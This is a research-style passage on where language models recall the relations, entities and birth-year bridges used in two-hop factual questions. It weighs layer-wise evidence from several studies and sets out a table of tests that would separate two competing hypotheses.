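*Relation Before Entity* (2026) tested four model architectures on eight families of prompts, including countries, verb tenses and chemical elements. Information about the relation began to control the output in the middle layers, and information about the particular item only in late layers. If the first hop of a two-hop question used the same layers, few would remain for the second relation, whether the bridge was a country or a year. Biran and colleagues found bridges in much earlier layers, but they looked at the end of the description, where the model doesn't yet have to produce a word.

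Models recall some relations differently from others. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the range of possible answers to a relation predicts how well a probe can detect that relation and how strongly its features concentrate in single attention heads. This doesn't establish that relations with different ranges are recalled in different layers.

The closest evidence on numerical attributes concerns the periodic table. *Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) gave models prompts about an element's atomic number and tried to read the element's group (its column in the table) from the hidden states. Through the early and middle layers, this worked as well as with prompts about the group itself. In the later layers it worked much worse, so attributes that the next word doesn't require seem to fade. A year that the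 model recalls only as an intermediate step could fade the same way before the second look-up.

Heinzerling and Inui, and El-Shangiti and colleagues, found that approximate birth years were available about a third of the way through the layers of Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, which is weak evidence against a late first hop. The exact digits that a Nobel question needs could still be determined in later layers.

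Two versions of the hypothesis remain, and they lead to different predictions. In one, models recall birth years in layers that are too late. In the other, they recall birth years early enough, but their upper layers can't look up laureates because the training text seldom combined laureates with other facts.

| Test | Birth years come too late | Upper layers lack the laureates |
|---|---|---|
| Layer at which the bridge first becomes readable | much later for 1954 than for Cambodia | about the same |
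| Birth year as the second relation | works well | works only if text often combined birth years with other facts |
| A country bridge with a rarely combined second relation | works well | fails |
| Copying the state for 1954 into an early layer | repairs the answer | repairs the answer |

Back-patching can't separate the two versions, because it gives the model a second pass through the lower layers in either case, but the first row can. The Patchscopes data that Yang, Kassner and colleagues collected from every layer of Mistral 7B could already show when each type of bridge first appears, though comparing the same people's birth countries and birth years would be fairer. A delay of around 14 layers for the year would support the first version. A delay of one or two layers would be far too small to account for a gap of more than 75 points.
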